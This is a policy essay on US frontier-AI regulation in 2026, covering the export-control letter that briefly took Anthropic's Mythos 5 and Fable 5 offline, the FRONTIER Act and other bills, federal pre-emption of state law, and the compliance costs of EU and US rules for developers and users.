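The federal government intervened in the release of frontier models before Congress had passed any of these bills. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

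Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

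Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns military intelligence in named countries, but the letter restricted every foreign person, including a Canadian office worker. The department had also never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Its export bureau had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill then before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau had none.

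*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, examines whether export rules cover use of the AI model Fable. Those rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights, architecture or code. The government's best reply is probably that a rival could distil the model from those answers. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. According to the essay, the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions, the main alternative, are an even weaker legal basis for restricting access, because the law granting them protects the exchange of information.

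The two sides also disagree about the danger. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken a request to fix problems seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to Lawfare, Anthropic says a tester found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software flaws. Anthropic also says the government already knew about these flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable skills.

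Mayer Brown cites reports that an American company had raised concerns with senior officials before the letter went out. The head of the export bureau denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. S&P Global quotes him saying the government makes "its own independent assessments", a job he assigned to CAISI. Because the government did not publish its reasoning with the letter, outsiders could not compare the two accounts.

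On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos again, and it later withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed this to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A customer with employees in Canada had already sued, but a court may never have to decide whether the controls were lawful now that they are gone.

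### Requests and a secret framework

The government slowed OpenAI with a request, without needing even a doubtful statute. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed to release the model in stages.

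By August the administration had written a framework for such reviews but had not published it. Sources briefed on the document told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The government gets 30 days to examine a model before release. During that time the developer limits its own employees' access, stores the model under high security and keeps detailed logs.

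These criteria make capability the trigger but don't state what level of capability is required. A developer therefore cannot tell whether its next model is covered, and a rival cannot tell whether officials treated both companies alike. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the arrangement covered, who was allowed to read the framework, and whether companies under review could share their models with foreign governments.

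The framework exempts open models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a check before release matters most for these models.

On 29 September, Trump and leading figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a public, voluntary accord, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The accord leaves open the possibility that Congress will later turn these steps into law.

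Critics have attacked the interventions from opposite directions. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defended the president's earlier strategy of favouring innovation and warned that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators said the government could not be passive as such capabilities emerged, but objected that it had acted on an undisclosed security concern and with an order that took effect at once.

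### What Congress might put in its place

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have written two versions of a federal bill. The first, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, was a discussion draft dated 2 June. Its main duties fell on large frontier developers, but it also dealt with workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the threshold for these developers as more than $500 million in revenue, the same as in the state laws.

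Those developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and hire auditors. They would also have to hire a private "independent verification organisation", licensed by CAISI, to judge whether their plans reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That goes beyond the Illinois audit, which covers only compliance. The government could seek penalties and injunctions against companies that failed to comply.

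The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts CAISI's present budget at $15 million. The draft would authorise $100 million a year, though Congress would still have to vote the money each year. It would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. State attorneys general could receive the confidential reports and enforce the law too, so it could still be enforced if the federal government did not act.

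The second version is the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as introduced on 23 July. As introduced, it has three tiers, each with all the duties of the one below. The lowest tier covers frontier developers, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. The middle tier covers large developers, which also have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The top tier covers very large developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, and only they would need a verification organisation.

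Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That focus keeps the regulator's job manageable, but a start-up with almost no sales would stay out of the large tier, as it does under the state laws. The bill lets officials raise its thresholds by rule, but its summary mentions no power to lower them, so Congress would have to change them to cover an efficient model that became dangerous at 10^25 operations.

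Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation would have to last about two and a half years to match the EU's maximum fine for a company with €30 billion in turnover, though several simultaneous violations would reach it sooner.

Senators were negotiating a separate bill in September. It would reportedly make companies responsible for designing safe products and give the federal courts a role (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft also reportedly included a power to block models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

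| Proposal | Trigger | Strongest power | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Penalties and court injunctions | No state rules on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | 10^26 operations, then revenue and AI spending | Emergency orders against training, release or internal use | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
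| Senate draft, September | AI developers, with terms under negotiation | Blocking unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that by mid-September the full House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills its committees had approved over the summer. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

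### One national rule or fifty

The last column of the table has caused much of the trouble. A federal law "pre-empts" state laws when it stops states from regulating the same subject. Developers generally want pre-emption because it would give them one set of rules to follow. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter" when the June draft came out.

That draft would have blocked state laws aimed at model development, including a California requirement to publish summaries of training data. It left alone state laws on the use of AI, as well as product liability, civil rights and privacy law. The block would have expired after three years. The FRONTIER Act narrows the block to state laws on the catastrophic risks that the bill itself covers. According to a press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, this change satisfied Public Knowledge, a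 consumer advocacy group, which now supports the bill. But the bill's summary mentions no expiry date.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the pre-emption. It also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation, whereas the June draft at least protected them from retaliation.

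The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in California's reporting duty. Under the FRONTIER Act, California could not fill that gap with a reporting duty of its own. This would matter little at first, because the federal definition of an incident is better than California's. It would matter more when the next unexpected event exposed a gap in the federal definition, because only Congress could fix it. Fifty different state definitions would be a real nuisance for developers, but so far the states have mostly copied one another.

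### Stopping a release without arbitrary power

Requiring a developer to publish plans and report incidents will not stop it from releasing something dangerous. OpenAI had the power to decide whether to release Astra. A power to block releases would let a government overrule such a decision before anyone was hurt.

The June letter is the best argument for caution. Officials acted on undisclosed evidence, under a legal theory their own department had previously rejected, against only one of several companies with similar products. That company was already feuding with part of the government. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order and linked it to the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. The letter may have been justified on the facts, but nobody outside the government could check, and that lack of outside scrutiny is a large part of what makes a power arbitrary.

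The FRONTIER Act would replace this with a defined procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

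If this procedure had applied in June, the outcome would have depended on evidence. The bill defines a catastrophic risk with casualty and damage thresholds close to California's, and it counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is not publicly available elsewhere. The order should therefore have failed if Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, though it might have stood if the jailbreak unlocked much more than that.

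However, a federal official would have to follow this procedure only when restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter relied on a different ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could avoid the hearing by citing that ground again, unless a court or Congress had ruled it out.

Even with the time limits, a mistaken order could take away most of a developer's lead over open-weight models in cyber skills, because the two periods add up to 135 days and the lead is six to seven months. If the model really were dangerous, those 135 days would give defenders time to repair the software it could attack.

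Any such order also needs someone who can establish what the model does. Verification organisations could help, since they would have access to a developer's records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. But they would work only at the very large developers, which would also pay them. For other developers, the secretary would depend on government testers. If there were too few testers, the secretary would have to either wait for proof or act on a rival's tip.

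## What each approach costs developers and users of AI

Paying government testers is probably a small part of the cost of regulating AI. Companies also have to do the testing, paperwork and supervision that the rules require, and which companies have to do this depends largely on what triggers the rules.

Rules based on training compute or developer size put most of the cost on a few rich firms. Use-based rules spread the cost across everyone who sells or uses a listed type of system. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), written for the Digital Omnibus proposal, estimates that up to about 7,400 EU companies might provide high-risk systems. Many more will use them, while only a handful of American firms build frontier models.

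A capability trigger makes every covered developer pay for tests, but only those with dangerous models pay for the strictest safeguards, which can be expensive. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of Astra adds about 20% to the inference compute involved. Under an autonomy trigger, the main cost is the labour that automation would have saved. If a law made a clerk spend two minutes confirming each of 100,000 refunds a year, the company would need about two full-time clerks, and the cost would rise with every extra refund.

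In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission argued that developers would eventually pass their compliance costs on to users. Developers of frontier models may not be able to pass on all of these costs, because some customers can switch to a free open-weight model if prices rise.

### The Commission's estimate and its critics

The same assessment contains the most detailed official estimate of what high-risk rules cost. It lists the work that each requirement creates, estimates the hours and multiplies them by typical wages. For an average system that costs €170,000 to develop, the duties on data, documentation and information came to roughly €10,000. Companies would do some of this work anyway, so the Commission reduced the figure to between €6,000 and €7,000, about 4% of the development cost. A check by an outside assessor, where required, would add €3,000 to €7,500.

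For all high-risk systems together, the Commission expected compliance to cost €100 million to €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for outside checks. These totals leave out human oversight, which would cost the user of a system an estimated €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If 200 employers bought the same hiring tool, its provider would pay perhaps €7,000 once, but the employers would together pay €1 million to €1.6 million a year for oversight, unless they would have had someone check the results anyway.

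Critics arrived at much larger numbers. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* presented an estimate from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. CEPS, a research institute that had co-written the cost study behind the Commission's assessment, defended its own work in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). The reply explains that the think tank had probably applied the study's highest compliance cost, 17% of spending on a system, to all AI investment.

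The Commission's figures support that explanation. Its higher forecast put EU investment in AI from 2021 to 2025 at about €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be 10% of the total, so the cost falls to about €3.1 billion over five years. It would be lower still for companies that already met some of the requirements.

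Mueller's other figure, a cost of up to €400,000 for a small firm with one high-risk product, is harder to dismiss. Most of it is for a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls how it designs and checks its products. CEPS had estimated that a firm without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out, assuming that most companies making AI systems already had such procedures, and thought that including it would be "misleading". Mueller told Tech Monitor that this assumption only confirmed that the law would favour established firms.

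Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, has a point when he quotes the cost study's warning that the upfront expense could "effectively impose an entry barrier" for small firms. The Commission concluded in its assessment that the rules would create no such barrier, but conceded that its support for small companies would not completely offset their costs. The low estimate is therefore plausible for an established maker of medical devices, and the high one for a start-up selling its first hiring tool. Nobody knows how many firms are in the start-up's position, because the high-risk duties have not yet begun.

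In 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which it predicted would save €297 million to €433 million a year. At least half of the savings came from relaxing a duty to make staff "AI literate", meaning that they understand the AI systems they work with. Officials assumed that the duty cost each of 222,750 companies €1,000. The figure is a guess, but it illustrates how a small duty becomes expensive when it applies to every adopter. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, called the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided".

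### A small vendor and a frontier developer

Official figures for American frontier laws are scarcer. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed ballot measure would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year to run a commission overseeing certain frontier developers. The office said these companies would cover this through fees, including annual charges of up to 0.5% of their revenue from California. The estimate doesn't include what developers would spend on compliance, and they seem to have published little about that.

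Perault, whose venture capital firm has a financial interest in lighter rules for start-ups, argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance but start-ups cannot. A rough comparison of two hypothetical companies tests this claim. One is a small vendor with €2 million in annual revenue that sells one high-risk hiring tool. Its costs in the table are estimates from the Commission and CEPS. The other is a frontier developer with $10 billion in annual revenue that spends $50 million a year on compliance, enough for 100 specialists at $300,000 each and $20 million of outside testing and audits. Both revenue figures and the developer's spending are invented.

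| Company | Revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vendor with a quality system already | €2 million | €6,500, once | 0.3% |
| Small vendor without one, first year | €2 million | €193,000–330,000 | 10–17% |
| The same vendor, later years | €2 million | €71,400 | 3.6% |
| Frontier developer | $10 billion | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Developer just above the state laws' revenue threshold | $500 million | $50 million | 10% |

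Perault is right that fixed costs are harder for small firms to bear. But the heaviest burden in the table comes from a law that regulates uses, where he wants regulation to focus. He would mostly enforce existing laws against harmful uses, though, which would spare the vendor the paperwork. American frontier laws already exempt start-ups with little revenue from their strictest duties.

The vendor may pay less than the table shows. The AI Act allows the smallest firms a simplified quality management system, and the Commission proposed in 2025 to extend this to all small and medium-sized firms. The developer in the last row could probably also manage with a smaller programme. But testing a model for dangerous abilities costs much the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

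Delay could cost a frontier developer more than the paperwork would. If a new model would earn an extra $200 million a month, a 45-day suspension under the FRONTIER Act would cost $300 million, six times the assumed compliance budget. Users would lose access too, as they did in June when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* adds that holding back several generations of models would give great power to the few people with access and expose society to a sudden jump in capability on release.

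### Gains from wide adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology and too little to who uses it. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024) describes AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, finds uses across the economy, and depends on further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity, for example, raised productivity much more once companies reorganised their factories and invented household appliances.

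In one of Ding's historical cases, the US economy grew faster than Britain's or Germany's between 1870 and 1914. He attributes this to the spread of machine tools through almost every branch of American industry, not to leadership in new sectors such as chemicals.

If AI follows this pattern, much of its value will come from ordinary companies that find uses for it by trying it. A rule that discourages thousands of them could cost an economy more than a rule that slows a few developers. This is why Ball and Ramakrishnan worried about Texas's HB 1709, which might have imposed duties on a company just for advertising a job online.

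Ding gives examples of rules that slowed adoption in China. Censorship and requirements to store data inside the country made it hard for small businesses to use foreign cloud services. Draft rules in 2023 would have required developers to verify that their training data was true, a serious obstacle for models trained on text from across the internet. The government later relaxed some of these provisions.

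Those rules affected far more uses than the EU's high-risk list, which the Commission expected to cover 5% to 15% of AI applications, so Ding's argument counts most against broad or vague rules on use. A narrow rule on hiring tools leaves a company free to experiment with AI in its accounts department or warehouse. Ding told Kevin Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that he focuses on training ordinary engineers, for instance at community colleges, so regulation is not his main concern. He also said that technologies like AI take decades to affect productivity across an economy. Frontier rules can also slow adoption if they delay the models that everyone else builds on.

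### What firms do near a threshold

Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, so the owner of a firm with 49 has a reason not to hire. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) studies this effect with data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. It uses an economic model of how firms grow to estimate what the firms' sizes and productivity would have been without the rules.

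The laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They cost the country 3.4% of GDP, but would have cost 1.3% if wages had been free to fall. Workers lost the most, large firms lost a little, and small firms gained.

The 3.4% figure does not carry over to AI, because the French rules affected employment throughout the economy and more than half of the loss depended on wages that could not fully adjust. The incentive to stay small does carry over, most clearly to use-based laws that exempt small businesses, because many ordinary firms are close to any size limit.

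It is a weaker guide to frontier developers. At a profit margin of 10%, a developer that owed $50 million a year after crossing the $500 million revenue threshold would have to double its revenue to cover the amount. A fast-growing company could double its revenue quickly, though, and few investors would want it to stop growing. Training compute is easier to adjust than revenue, because a developer can stop just below a compute threshold and improve its model in other ways.

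The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer precedent for use-based rules. It took effect in May 2018 and applied to any company worldwide that handled EU residents' personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

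Most of the apps that left had few users, so their loss mattered little. Janßen and colleagues were more concerned about the apps that developers never launched. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which ideas would succeed, so they abandoned good ones along with bad ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

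Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed that GDPR caused the fall in the number of apps. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and the fall began in March 2018, before the law applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop. This is a strong objection to the finding about apps that left, because Janßen and colleagues cannot tell which apps developers withdrew and which Google removed.

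Google's clean-up is a weaker objection to the finding about new apps, because it cannot explain why the number of new apps had also fallen by about half in Apple's store by late 2018. Something else might still have affected both stores, and since GDPR applied worldwide, there was no unaffected group of apps for comparison. A survey of 650 German developers offers more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

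The percentages don't apply to AI, because GDPR covered tiny apps that earned almost nothing and also reduced income from targeted advertising, which the AI Act's high-risk duties do not do. The reasoning about unpredictable success still applies to small companies that sell hiring or credit tools, since a fixed cost could deter them from developing a product that would have succeeded. The Commission expected that some developers might move their investment to uses outside the high-risk list.

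Some abandoned products are no loss to society, though. The Commission gives the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if its maker does not have to stop it from discriminating against women.

### Models that anyone can download

A law that made developers pay for all later misuse of their models would fall hardest on those that publish model weights. These developers cannot control the copies and receive no payment for most of them, so they cannot raise prices to cover the expected cost of lawsuits, as a company that sells access to a closed model can.

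The essay *How should AI be regulated?* describes the journalist Timothy Lee's argument against California's SB 1047. Lee argued that Meta could be liable if a criminal removed the safeguards from one of its open-weight models, so the company might stop publishing its models.

SB 1047 was less severe than Lee's example suggests, since it would have required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nobody would misuse their models. That standard could still require a developer to test what a model can do with its safeguards removed. The developer would know the cost of that test before release, unlike the cost of unlimited liability. But if the model failed the test, keeping the weights private might be the only adequate precaution, and that would also deny them to everyone who would have used them safely.

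That loss could be large. The Economist notes that many American companies and researchers rely on Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Banning these models would raise costs for American users, while the Chinese developers would still have a vast market at home. A use-based rule would leave the models available, though a small firm that adapted one for hiring could take on a provider's duties.

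### Trust and the price of an accident

Rules can also bring companies customers. The Commission argued that buyers would trust regulated systems more, and that clear requirements would make developers more willing to invest. It expected small firms to gain the most, because they lack famous brands and large legal departments. They would also need to learn only one set of rules to sell across the EU. For comparison, the Commission estimated that registering for value-added tax in every member state costs €80,000 to €90,000 a year.

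A vendor that charges €10,000 a year for its hiring tool would need only one extra customer to cover the Commission's low estimate of compliance costs. It would need eight to pay for the upkeep of a new quality management system, before its other expenses. It is unclear whether trust would bring in that many. The Commission assumed that demand would rise but did not measure it, and acknowledged that the overall effect would depend on whether the extra demand outweighed the extra cost.

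It did cite one encouraging result from finance. Firms that joined a regulatory sandbox, where they could test products under official supervision, raised 15% more capital on average over the next two years. But the firms that regulators admit may be more promising to begin with.

A serious AI accident would also be costly, even for companies that had done nothing wrong. Customers might abandon similar products, and legislators might respond with harsher rules. The Economist points out that the United States founded its central bank after the financial panic of 1907 and its securities regulator during the Great Depression.

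Suppose ten frontier developers each spend $50 million a year on compliance, or $500 million in total, and a major accident would cost $100 billion. The rules would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.5 percentage points, say from 2% to 1.5%. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be enough. Nobody can measure changes this small in the probability of an event that has never happened.
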